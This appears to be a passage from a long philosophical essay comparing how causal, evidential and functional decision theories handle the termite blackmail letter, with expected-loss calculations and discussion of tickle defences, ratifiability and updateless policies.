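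In a note to his exchange on MIRI's blog, Soares explains that the functional graph becomes the causal one if one relabels the procedure's node "Predisposition" and intervenes on the act instead. The two agents can therefore use nearly the same graph but intervene on different nodes.

Having received the letter, the functional agent intervenes on what her procedure outputs when it sees the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the reader that this changes the probability of getting the letter but not the probability of termites, and they leave the arithmetic as an exercise. With a perfect predictor, and assuming that she sends no money if nobody asks for it, it goes like this:

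| | Output is "pay" | Output is "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of termites | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of getting the letter | 90% | 10% |
| If there are termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| If there are none | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |
| Expected loss | $100,900 | $100,000 |

The bottom row gives the same expected losses that payers and refusers face before any letter arrives. Refusing is better by $900 for the functional agent, compared with $1,000 for the causal agent. The difference is smaller because the functional agent imagines paying only in the 90% of cases in which a payer would get the letter, while the causal agent has the letter and imagines paying with certainty.

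The whole $900 comes from houses without termites, since both outputs lead to the same loss in an infested house. This is a little strange, because a functional agent who holds the letter and knows she will refuse can be sure that her house is infested. She still counts the houses without termites because FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, does not have her update on the letter.

If the predictor is right with probability r, a payer gets the letter with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, and refusing is better by c times that probability. In the running example, this advantage is $892 at 99% accuracy, $820 at 90%, and $500 if the predictor guesses at random, so a functional agent refuses at any level of accuracy.

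*Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates the expected loss slightly differently. Levinstein and Soares list four states of the world, with and without the letter and with and without termites, but their payoff depends only on the termites and on whether the agent's output is "pay". A payer therefore loses $1,000 even in the states where no letter comes. With p = 10%, their formulas give an expected loss of $101,000 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, which are the causal agent's figures in the middle row of the first table.

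The correction weakens one claim but doesn't change the verdict. Levinstein and Soares say that not paying dominates, and on their figures it is $1,000 better with or without termites. On the corrected figures, it is better without termites but makes no difference with them. Their verbal explanation is more accurate than their arithmetic. They say that paying would only change the conditions under which the predictor sends the letter, which doesn't improve the agent's situation.

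### What if she had paid?

Suppose a causal agent and a functional agent each get the letter, refuse to pay, and then find termites. Someone asks each what would have happened if she had paid.

The causal agent reasons that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, so she would have lost $1,001,000. In that scenario, the predictor wrongly predicted that she would refuse. The functional agent reasons that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter. She would still have had termites and lost $1,000,000, the same amount she lost when she refused.

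Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the causal agent's decision to refuse but object to how CDT reaches it. In their version of the case, the predictor never errs and the agent knows this, yet she evaluates paying by imagining that the predictor errs at the very moment she chooses. They take this as a hint of why CDT goes wrong in other problems.

The causal agent treats the letter's arrival as fixed. If that is a mistake, it loses her no money here, because the letter itself is worth nothing to her. In Newcomb's problem, she treats the contents of box B as fixed, and they may be worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine questioning a causal agent who has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. She says she is glad she didn't take B alone, since she would have left with nothing. But people who predictably take B alone leave with $1,000,000.

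Levinstein and Soares use an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to press the same complaint. Death has forecast which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow, and has already decided to go there. She dies if he finds her, and she values her life at $1,000. He is a perfect predictor of her choices, but for $1 she can buy a truly random coin that he cannot predict, and let it decide where she goes. This would give her an even chance of survival. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed when she compares her options. Whatever she believes about where he is, at least one of the cities then seems to offer an even chance or better, so going there is worth at least $500. The coin is worth $499. She declines it, although she knows that without it she will certainly die. (Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might tell her to buy the coin.)

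That result is uncomfortable for the causal theorist, but it concerns a different problem. She can defend her answer about the letter in several ways.

One defence of holding the letter fixed is that this is how we ordinarily understand the question of what would happen if the homeowner paid. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can see that box B is empty and wonders what she would get if she took only that box. He says that, by the normal rules of English, she would get an empty box. Similarly, if the homeowner paid now, she would still have the letter and would be $1,000 poorer. Schwarz grants, crediting Terence Horgan, that when a predictor is very reliable, people can also understand such a question in a "backtracking" sense, in which they reason from a different choice now to what must have been different earlier. But they can still understand it in the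 ordinary sense, which becomes the more natural one as the predictor becomes less reliable.

The causal agent can also deny that she is imagining anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the causal theorist pictures the agent's body doing one thing while her decision procedure outputs another. Schwarz questions this in a passage quoted in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs "one box". Likewise, the causal agent can imagine that her procedure outputs "pay" and that the earlier forecast was wrong. A wrong forecast is contradictory only if "infallible" means that the predictor could not possibly err, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume infallibility only for simplicity. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the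 mistake she imagines is unlikely but possible. A functional theorist may still object that she treats her choice as having no bearing on how likely the mistake was.

The functional agent's answer is odd too, because she imagines that the letter never came while she is looking at it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that both theories' hypotheticals contain impossibilities and that "the only difference is a practical one", meaning that functional agents end up richer. But causal and functional agents do equally well against the letter, so comparing their wealth doesn't favor either theory here.

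The functional agent's answer has a further problem. She describes a scenario in which no letter comes, so she doesn't pay in it. But it is trivially true that if she had paid, she would have paid, so this scenario can't be what would have happened if she had paid. Schwarz makes this criticism about a case of ordinary blackmail, and it applies here too. He recommends that functional theorists stop making claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and talk only about what would happen if FDT had a certain output. The two answers then no longer conflict. The causal agent says what would have followed from her paying, and the functional agent says what would have followed from her procedure yielding "pay" as its response to the letter. They still disagree about which of these should guide her choice, but we can't use this case to settle the disagreement, because both lead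 her to refuse.

### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares also uses his view that every decision makes some outcomes impossible to defend reasoning about impossibilities more generally. In the exchange on MIRI's blog, he says that ruling out outcomes in this way is what makes deciding possible. Someone who writes a program that compares acts and outputs the best one makes it contradictory for that program to output a worse one. Similarly, he says, the author of tax software arranges things so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is one that completes the tax return.

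Soares frames the choice as whether to pay $1,000 to make sure that the letter appears only when the agent has no termites. Paying for that is a poor purchase. He says that even after receiving the letter, she should not think "if I pay, I will have no termites", since this is false. She should compare the two columns of outcomes in the functional agent's table and choose the one with the better mixture.

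It is less obvious how she can still consider all the outcomes when she knows that she has the letter. Soares suggests that she think of herself as not yet sure whether her situation is consistent. Perhaps she really has received the letter, or perhaps the predictor is only considering a scenario in which she has the letter and no termites. In the second case, her refusal keeps the scenario from becoming real. Soares sums this up as "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A refuser never gets to prove the letter false, because the predictor knows that she would and so doesn't send it when she has no termites.

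Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory. To work out how rational players will play, a theorist starts from the end of the game and asks what a player would do at a point that rational players would never reach. The answer explains why they don't reach it.

Soares's correspondent grants that FDT is the best procedure to have beforehand, but thinks that an agent who cares about her own future should then do whatever is best given what she knows, "as per CDT". This disagreement would be serious in many problems, but it makes no practical difference here because a CDT agent also refuses. In the same exchange, Soares argues more simply that paying amounts to burning $1,000 whatever the agent has learned, because it can't affect the termites. A causal agent could make the same argument. Soares's account of contradictions is more useful for explaining how someone who thinks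 the letter depends on her decision can refuse without being confused about the termites, since it isn't needed to show that refusing is right.

### Does the verdict need a theory of dependence?

The functional agent's calculation started from a graph that Yudkowsky and Soares drew by hand. Nobody yet has a general method for finding such graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to use an operator that computes what the world would be like if any given logical statement were true, but they don't know how to define one. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are, since a predictor might run only a decent approximation of the agent's reasoning. But they say it is clear what depends on what in all the problems they discuss. Soares claims more modestly that he and his colleagues know how to handle "many simple cases".

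*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* is much harsher, arguing that FDT almost never gives a recommendation. A predictor will rarely run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, so applying FDT requires knowing what a different algorithm would have output if, impossibly, the agent's had output something else. The essay argues that there is no fact about this.

Will MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. The essay quotes his example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which a foreign calculator is just like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and none where the ordinary one shows a minus sign. Whether the two calculators compute the same thing depends on how the foreigners use the sign, which nothing in the machines themselves determines. If they use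 it as everyone else does, the calculators compute different things, but if they use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same thing in different notation.

These are good objections to FDT as a general theory, but the verdict on the letter survives most of them. Suppose that nobody can say how the predictor's forecast would change if the agent's procedure output "pay". Let a be the probability that she would then get the letter if she had termites, and b the probability that she would get it if she had none. Her expected loss from the output "pay" is

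pL + c × [pa + (1 − p)b]

and her expected loss from "refuse" is pL, whether or not the letter comes. So refusing is never worse, and it is better unless a payer would never get the letter at all. The functional agent doesn't need to know a or b to decide. She can even suppose that the forecast doesn't depend on her procedure in any way.

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, how far the prediction depends on her procedure determines whether she should take one box or both, so the missing theory matters a great deal. FDT's calculation for the letter works just as well without the theory, so its success there is no evidence that anyone can supply it.

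The calculation requires that the termites don't depend on her procedure. This assumption seems safe, because termites don't work out what a homeowner will do about a letter, but it can be questioned. Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something false for the sake of argument, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If the functional agent reasons this way about a procedure that in fact outputs "refuse", then supposing that it outputs "pay" lets her derive anything, including that her house has no termites. MacAskill raises a related worry. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, FDT might imply that it would change along with her decision, and the same could be said of a termite colony.

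To avoid these results, functional theorists must restrict what follows from an impossible supposition. A more formal notation doesn't automatically supply that restriction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* adds variables for the mechanisms behind ordinary events, which allows a precise definition of updatelessness. But for a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason alike, the paper shows different graphs from the causal and functional theorists' perspectives.

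In the letter case, the agent can also avoid impossible suppositions. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose that she is *the kind of agent* who would choose a certain act. Such agents could exist, so the supposition involves no mathematical falsehood. A homeowner who reasoned this way before any letter came would compare payers with refusers and get the same $100,900 and $100,000 as the functional agent.

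## Can self-knowledge stop an evidential agent from paying?

The case against EDT assumes that the homeowner would learn something about her house by paying. Evidentialists have long replied to such cases that an agent who knew herself well enough would learn nothing of the sort. Perhaps a homeowner who knew her own motives would be like the restaurant owner who has tasted his own food, in which case EDT would recommend that she not pay.

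### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells developed this reply in the early 1980s, and philosophers call it the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an agent in Newcomb's problem whose left little finger tickles if and only if the million is in box B. Once she notices whether it tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

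Real agents don't have such a finger. Eells argued that a rational agent has something just as good, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which the literature calls a "metatickle". If some hidden cause makes her more likely to choose an act, it must do so by affecting what she believes and wants, because she decides on that basis. So once she knows what she believes and wants, her act can't give her any more evidence about the hidden cause. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets this out as a short derivation. If M is the agent's knowledge of her motives, A her act and S the state of the world, it ends with

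P(S | A and M) = P(S | M)

*Egan and Agents*, a defence of a modified EDT, discusses an example by Huw Price that shows how this works. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, but the chocolate itself does no harm. Eating chocolate is therefore a sign of a coming migraine, so EDT seems to tell Coco to abstain. On Eells's view, though, the state can make a rational person eat chocolate only by making him want it. If Coco has already noticed how much he wants chocolate, eating it is no further sign of a migraine, so he may as well eat it.

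### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, added that a rational agent should choose a ratifiable act, meaning one that still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it. This test requires that an agent can decide on one act and do another. Otherwise, once she supposes that she has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, she can't ask how well she would do by taking two.

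Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable if the predictor forecasts decisions. Suppose the agent has decided to take B alone. The probability that B is full is then 99%, whatever she then does, so taking B alone is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If she has decided to take both, the probability is 1%, and taking both is again worth $1,000 more, so only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

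According to the tickle defence, a self-aware agent who applies unmodified EDT will agree with CDT, whereas Jeffrey's test changes the theory. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* draws a similar distinction between defending evidential theories unrevised and revising them conservatively. If the homeowner refused to pay only because of Jeffrey's test, the letter would still count against the original EDT.

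### What exactly does the predictor forecast?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the tickle defence fails against the letter because the evidential agent "pays up even if she has perfect self-knowledge", and that ratifiability fails because she pays even if she knows she is going to pay. They give no calculation for either claim. Casper (2020) agrees in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, saying that the defences fail when a bad choice is perfectly correlated with a good outcome.

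To check the claim about ratifiability, we need to know what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the homeowner decides to pay but the post loses her cheque, or she decides to refuse but clicks the wrong button at her bank and pays. Such slips are rare and have nothing to do with termites. A predictor might forecast only what she will decide, or what she will do, slips included. Here are her expected losses after a letter from a perfect predictor of each kind.

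| What the predictor forecasts | What she has decided | Loss if she pays | Loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her decision | To pay | $1,000 | $0 |
| Her decision | To refuse | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act | To pay | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act | To refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor forecasts her decision, she has no termites given that she has decided to pay. She would still have none if her cheque went missing, and she would be $1,000 better off, so paying is not ratifiable. Given that she has decided to refuse, she has termites, and paying by accident would only add to her loss. Refusing is therefore ratifiable, and an evidential agent who follows Jeffrey's rule does not pay.

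If the predictor forecasts whether she actually pays, a lost cheque means that her house has termites. The predictor would have foreseen the loss, and would have written to someone who was not going to pay only if her house had termites. Once she has decided to pay, she therefore hopes very much that the cheque arrives, so paying is ratifiable. Refusing is not, because someone who has decided to refuse should hope that she pays by mistake.

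As the case is worded, Yudkowsky and Soares are right about ratifiability. The letter is about whether the homeowner is "going to pay", and their predictor never errs, so it must foresee lost cheques too. But people who imagine the case probably have in mind a predictor who studies how the homeowner thinks, and studying her psychology would not reveal that the post will lose a cheque.

Whether paying is ratifiable depends on whether the act is still evidence about termites once the recipient has taken her decision into account. Casper's explanation in terms of perfect correlation doesn't fit these results. Suppose a predictor is right about acts 99% of the time, and equally reliable when the recipient slips. Even once she has decided to pay, termites are far more likely if she doesn't pay than if she does, so paying is ratifiable although the correlation is imperfect. If a predictor instead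 forecasts decisions perfectly and slips happen one time in a billion, the correlation between act and termites among recipients is almost perfect, yet paying is not ratifiable.

### When no act is ratifiable

Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratifiability requirements because these sometimes forbid every act, an objection they credit to Andy Egan. Egan's psychopath button case, which *Egan and Agents* quotes, can illustrate the problem. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing is not ratifiable, because if he has decided to press, he is probably a psychopath and should hope that his finger slips. Refraining is not ratifiable either, because a decision not to press suggests that he is probably not a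 psychopath, which makes pressing look like a good idea.

The termite letter can produce the same result if the predictor foresees some slips but not others. Let s be the fraction that it foresees, and suppose that it always forecasts decisions correctly and never expects a slip that doesn't come. If the homeowner has decided to pay but accidentally doesn't, her probability of termites is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

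With the usual sums, paying is ratifiable once this probability reaches 0.1%, because the expected damage is then at least as large as the $1,000 she would save. That happens when s is about 0.9%, so a predictor who foresees one slip in a hundred makes paying ratifiable. By a similar calculation, refusing is ratifiable only if s is below about 0.011%, or one slip in 9,000.

Between these two values, neither act is ratifiable, because once a homeowner has decided on one, she expects to lose less by accidentally doing the other. If the predictor foresees one in every thousand slips, a homeowner who has decided to pay expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and only about $111 if she accidentally refuses. One who has decided to refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 if she refuses and about $992,000 if she accidentally pays.

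In the original scandal version, where the demand is two thirds of the possible loss, this happens for nearly every value of s. If the researcher foresees half of all slips, an accidental act gives no evidence about the scandal, so its probability stays at 0.4%. An agent that has decided to pay $100 million would expect to lose only $0.6 million if it accidentally refused. An agent that has decided to refuse is certain to lose $150 million, but would expect to lose $100.6 million if it accidentally paid.

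So Jeffrey's rule recommends keeping the money only when the predictor has almost no ability to predict the agent's slips. This helps the evidentialist in few cases, and it stops helping for reasons that seem to have little to do with whether paying is sensible.

### Knowing one's own motives

The tickle defence assumes that a common cause produces both the act and what the act is evidence of. Nothing causes both the termites and the payment, but the homeowner's disposition to pay or refuse causes both her act and the forecast, so that disposition is the relevant motive.

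Suppose the predictor relies only on this disposition, and the agent knows whether she is disposed to pay or refuse. If she is disposed to pay, she can infer from the letter that she has no termites. Refusing at the last moment would not be evidence of termites, so EDT recommends refusing. But if she reliably follows EDT, she was not disposed to pay. If she is disposed to refuse, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, and EDT again recommends refusing, which saves her $1,000. An agent who reliably follows EDT and fully knows her own disposition must therefore be disposed to refuse.

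This contradicts the claim that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, if "self-knowledge" means knowledge of her motives. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their predictor forecasts what she will do, whatever the cause. If it would foresee even a payer's last-minute change of heart, refusing is still evidence of termites for someone who knows she is disposed to pay, so she pays despite knowing her motives.

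Huttegger quotes a more general objection from Lewis, who granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also cover people who aren't sure what motivates them. A homeowner who doesn't know whether she is disposed to pay will treat her act as evidence about her disposition, and hence about termites, so under EDT she should pay even if the predictor knows nothing about slips. Huttegger replies that the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories, and that any theory is hard to apply for someone who can't supply its inputs. CDT, for example, requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. This reply is reasonable for theories in general, but a causal agent needs no self-knowledge to refuse this letter.

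### Learning by deliberating

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms tried to explain this with a model of deliberation, which Huttegger modifies. In both models, the agent starts by assigning a probability to her choosing each act. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value, and what she learns about herself weakens the correlation between her act and the state of the world.

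Skyrms and Huttegger apply their models to Newcomb's problem, but the termite letter works in much the same way. Paying looks better to the homeowner as long as her probability of termites is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher if she refuses than if she pays, since a difference that large is worth more than $1,000 to her.

Skyrms assumes that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. A homeowner who starts out undecided would lean towards paying, and her growing confidence would narrow the gap. Once the gap reached a tenth of a percentage point, the two acts would look equally good, and she would stop there, almost but not fully certain that she will pay. A homeowner who started out nearly certain that she would refuse would end up refusing. For Newcomb's problem, Skyrms concluded that deliberation doesn't reliably make EDT agree with CDT, because an evidential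 agent can get stuck at a point where both acts look equally good.

Huttegger thinks that the homeowner stops deliberating too early. If her act and the state of the world are still correlated, she may have more to learn by thinking, even when her options look equally good. In his model the correlation keeps shrinking, however certain she is about her choice. She would lean towards paying at first, switch to refusing once the correlation became small enough, and end up certain that she will refuse. If she knows that the predictor foresaw her refusal, she should then also be certain that she has termites.

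Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. He says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He considers this position peculiar but not irrational. Unfortunately for the evidentialist, a predictor who can foresee slips puts the homeowner in a similar position, because she may know all her reasons and still not know whether her cheque will arrive.

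Khan finds a different limit to Huttegger's approach in a version of the Death in Damascus problem. The agent values survival at 10, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 1. Once her choice is no longer evidence of where Death will be, she should stay if the probability she is left with that he is in Aleppo is above 45%, and flee if it is below. Khan shows that Huttegger's model matches a leading causal theory, which has her flee with probability 0.474, only if her deliberation follows a very specific route. The blackmail letter doesn't raise this difficulty, because once the correlation is gone, refusing to pay is better by $1,000 whatever the probability of termites, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem.

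Some philosophers would remove the correlation more directly. Frank Ramsey held that an agent's present choice is never evidence about the past for her, though it may be for other people. If he was right, the homeowner can't treat paying as a sign that she has no termites, because any termites are already there. Huttegger claims less, since he allows that an act can be evidence about the past for the person choosing it. Ramsey's principle is hard to accept when the predictor never errs about acts. The homeowner knows that no recipient who pays has termites, and the principle requires her to ignore this when she considers paying.

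*Egan and Agents* recommends something similar as a revision of EDT. If a feature matters to the agent and correlates with her acts but is causally independent of them, she should ask whether EDT would mislead her about it. If so, she should calculate with "fictive" probabilities that are the same for every act. Termites seem to be such a feature, and if their probability is the same whether she pays or refuses, refusing comes out $1,000 ahead, whatever the predictor can foresee. But this requires her to set aside her actual probabilities, and an evidentialist who thinks those should guide her choice may feel that adopting the revision means conceding the argument against EDT.

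### Acts of probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge one way for an evidential agent to refuse even their infallible predictor, which is to be certain beforehand that she will. To evaluate paying, she needs

P(T | letter, pay) = P(T and pay | letter) / P(pay | letter)

If an evidential agent's probability of paying is zero, her expected utility conditional on paying is undefined, so refusing is the only act left for her to consider. She therefore refuses, and her certainty that she would not pay turns out to be justified.

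An evidential agent who is nearly certain she won't pay will still pay. If she gave herself even a one-in-a-billion chance of paying, she could still evaluate that option, and she would choose it, so her forecast of her own behaviour would be badly wrong.

Certainty would just as easily make an evidential agent pay, because if she were certain that she would pay, she could not evaluate refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares give a simpler example, in which an agent can take either $1 or $100. If she is certain that she will take the $1, EDT has her take it. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that suitably extreme beliefs about her own choices can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever else she knows about the world.

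The usual defence is that nobody should be certain of her own acts, because a cosmic ray might strike her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to raise a further problem for EDT, in which an agent avoids a good act because she would only ever do it by accident. The defence also rules out the only way they allow for an EDT agent to avoid paying, which is to be certain that she will refuse. Without that certainty, she can always evaluate paying.

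A comment under a post by Benya Fallenstein on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes an agent built to avoid such certainty by doing something else whenever it can prove which act it will take. When this agent faces the researcher from the scandal version, it therefore can't predict that it will hand over the money, but it knows that the researcher's forecast is correct. The commenter concludes that the agent would apparently pay, and that the tickle defence fails for it.

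Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Eells's and Jeffrey's proposals can be seen as ways of arriving at the right certainty. In Newcomb's problem, both proposals reduce the agent's probability of taking one box to zero, so she takes two. If the predictor forecasts decisions, they would also reduce her probability of paying to zero. If the predictor forecasts acts, Jeffrey's test would instead rule out refusing, and the agent would become certain that she will pay.

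She would then need some other source for her certainty that she will refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow James Joyce's complaint that EDT can't be called the correct theory of rational choice if evidential agents do well only when someone else has worked out the best act and convinced them that they will choose it. The complaint seems fair in this case. A homeowner who uses EDT to decide doesn't yet know what she will do, and if the predictor foresees her acts, EDT recommends paying.

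## Choosing a policy before the letter arrives

The defences of EDT that rely on self-knowledge start after the homeowner has received the letter and try to change what she can infer from her act. The formula she uses, E(V | Obs = letter, Act = a), conditions on both the letter and the act. The conditioning on the letter may be as much at fault as the conditioning on the act, which critics of EDT usually blame.

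*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum post that maps decision theories onto a grid, separates the question of what an agent supposes when she considers an act from the question of how a choice made before receiving information should relate to choices made afterwards. According to the post, debates on LessWrong are almost entirely about the first question. The two are not fully independent, according to the post, but in the letter case it is easy to vary one without changing the other.

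### A preference that reverses

Suppose the homeowner has heard the rumour and knows the predictor will apply its rule to her, but no letter has come yet. If she is an evidential agent, she expects to lose $100,900 if she is a payer and $100,000 if she is a refuser. She would therefore like to be a refuser, but she knows she will pay if the letter comes.

She might bind herself, for example by locking her savings in an account until the predictor loses interest. The predictor would foresee that she couldn't pay and treat her as a refuser. Binding herself is worth up to (1 − p)c, or $900, to her. In the original scandal version, the agent would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself, although it expects to lose only $0.6 million from the scandal. Causal and functional agents would pay nothing to bind themselves, since they already expect to refuse.

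Once the letter arrives, the evidential agent wants her savings back, because if she gets them out and pays the predictor, she has no termites. She would therefore accept any release fee below $999,000, and the arrangement works only if nobody will release the savings for such a fee. If the bank would release them for $50,000, she would pay both the bank and the predictor whenever her house was sound. Her expected loss would then rise to $145,900, which is more than if she had never locked up her savings.

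### Why the reversal counts against EDT

It is reasonable to change a plan in response to new evidence. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may sensibly buy one when it starts to rain. She wouldn't have paid that morning to stop shops from selling her one, because she wanted to be able to respond to the weather. The homeowner, however, already knows what the letter would say and how she would respond, and she would pay in advance to stop herself from responding that way.

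She would also pay up to $900 to a friend who burned any letter from the predictor and never told her whether one had come. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming. They cite the common view in economics that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, and they point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is rational to behave as though one had. Commitments take foresight and can cost money, and an agent who acted as she would have committed to act would avoid the expense.

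Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar case in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent who learns the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, so a reliable predictor will have left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and probably find a million dollars in it, so she pays the $1. Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be a problem for EDT but not a very serious one, since the fee stops her later self from making a choice that she now thinks is bad. The same defence applies to the homeowner who locks up her savings. Her precaution is sensible given how she will behave, but her later behaviour still needs defending.

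To see why the letter does her harm, it helps to sort the outcomes by what she observes.

| | Letter comes | No letter comes |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | 90% of the time, loses $1,000 | 10% of the time, loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuser | 10% of the time, loses $1,000,000 | 90% of the time, loses nothing |

If each observation were equally likely under both policies, picking the best response to each observation would also produce the best policy, which is why information is normally harmless. Here the policies differ in how often the letter comes and in what its absence means, since a payer who gets no letter can be certain that she has termites. An evidential agent holding the letter compares only the entries in the left column, where paying appears to save her $999,000.

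An evidentialist can reply that the economists' principle was never meant for cases where the chance of getting information depends on how one would respond to it. She can also say that her evidence has changed. With the letter in her hand, she knows that she isn't one of the refusers with sound houses, and it seems odd to let them influence her choice. Some causal theorists accept a similar conflict in their own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce both regard inconsistency over time as rational in problems like Newcomb's. But the causal agent's preferences don't conflict in the letter case, so only the evidentialist needs this defence there.

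She might also say that she loses money only because she has no way to bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a defence of this kind. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster through a sequence of choices. They argued that this doesn't count against a theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that their claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

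Evidentialists in particular should hesitate to use this defence. A causal agent who could bind herself before the prediction in Newcomb's problem would bind herself to take one box, and would usually leave with a million. So she too does badly only when she can't bind herself. An evidentialist who excuses her losses to the letter this way gives up one of her best arguments against CDT, that causal agents win less in Newcomb's problem.

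The evidential agent disapproves in advance of what she will do after the letter arrives, so something has gone wrong by her own standards. We can't tell from this conflict whether she is mistaken before the letter arrives or after it.

### An evidential theory without updating

Suppose she is right beforehand. She can then keep EDT's way of evaluating options but apply it to policies, using the beliefs she had before any letter could come. She chooses the policy π that maximises

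E(V | Policy = π)

and then does whatever π says about the observation she makes. This is updateless EDT. It still conditions, but on a policy rather than an act, and it leaves out Obs = letter.

If she learned that her policy is to pay, she would still put the probability of termites at 10%. She would learn only that she will receive a demand for $1,000 if her house is sound. She therefore prefers refusing by the same $900 as before. She still refuses when the letter arrives, so she gains nothing by locking her account or having a friend burn her post.

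This agent cares about good news as much as any evidentialist, but she judges how good the news is before the predictor has chosen whom to write to.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar theory in a footnote. Its agent conditions on the logical fact that her decision procedure outputs a certain act when given her observation, but not on the observation itself. They set it aside because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false logical sentences. Updateless EDT requires less, because a homeowner who doesn't know what she would do about such a letter can give each policy a probability, as she would any other uncertain fact about herself. But if she is already certain of her policy, she can't evaluate the alternative, so EDT's problem with options of probability zero remains.

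Under Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, the agent should also refuse to pay, but for a different reason. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made any predictions. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because this fits a hypothetical earlier plan, not because it would be good news. In the letter case, binding herself to refuse would have saved her $1,000 whenever her house was sound and cost her nothing otherwise. This holds whether she judges the binding by its effects or as news, because a binding made so early would causally influence the forecast.

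Theories of this kind must specify which earlier beliefs to use when evaluating policies. A newborn has no beliefs about termites, and an artificial agent might receive the message as its first input, leaving it no earlier time to plan. In such cases the theory must use beliefs the agent could have held but didn't, and it is unclear how to choose them. The choice hardly matters for the letter, because refusing is better at any probability of termites below 100%. Judged from before the rumour, when that probability was 1%, refusing is better by $990. The choice matters more when a policy harms the agent in one situation and benefits her in another, because which policy is better can then depend on how likely each situation seemed at the start.

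### A functional theory with updating

FDT also refuses to pay, and it too leaves the observation out of its conditioning. To find out how much this contributes, we can put the observation back. The agent then maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, letter) = a), Obs = letter)

She first sets the output of her procedure to "pay". The forecast changes to match, so the predictor writes only if she has no termites. She then keeps only the scenarios in which the letter came, and in all of them she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she sets the output to "refuse", the predictor writes only if she has termites, so she loses $1,000,000 in the scenarios that remain. She therefore pays, since that gives the smaller loss.

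Her graph has no arrow from her procedure to the termites, so she doesn't suppose that she can influence them. The probability she gives to termites varies with her procedure's output only because she discards the scenarios without a letter, and those scenarios differ for each output. Nothing in her graph influences the output, so setting it has the same effect on the probabilities as learning it. Her figures therefore match the evidential agent's at every level of accuracy.

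The order of updating and intervening matters. Suppose she first updates on the letter to get a probability q of termites, and then intervenes, holding q fixed but letting the arrival of the letter vary. With a perfect predictor, the expected loss is qL + (1 − q)c for the output "pay" and qL for "refuse". Refusing is better unless q is 100%, when the two are equal. But this agent has only half updated, because she uses the letter to form her opinion about termites and then evaluates her options by imagining scenarios in which it never came.

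Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing a different blackmail case, defend not updating on the message the agent has received. They argue that she still responds to the message, by intervening on the output her procedure gives when it sees a message instead of the output it gives when it sees none. In their view, she should consider the hypothesis that she might have observed something else if she acted differently.

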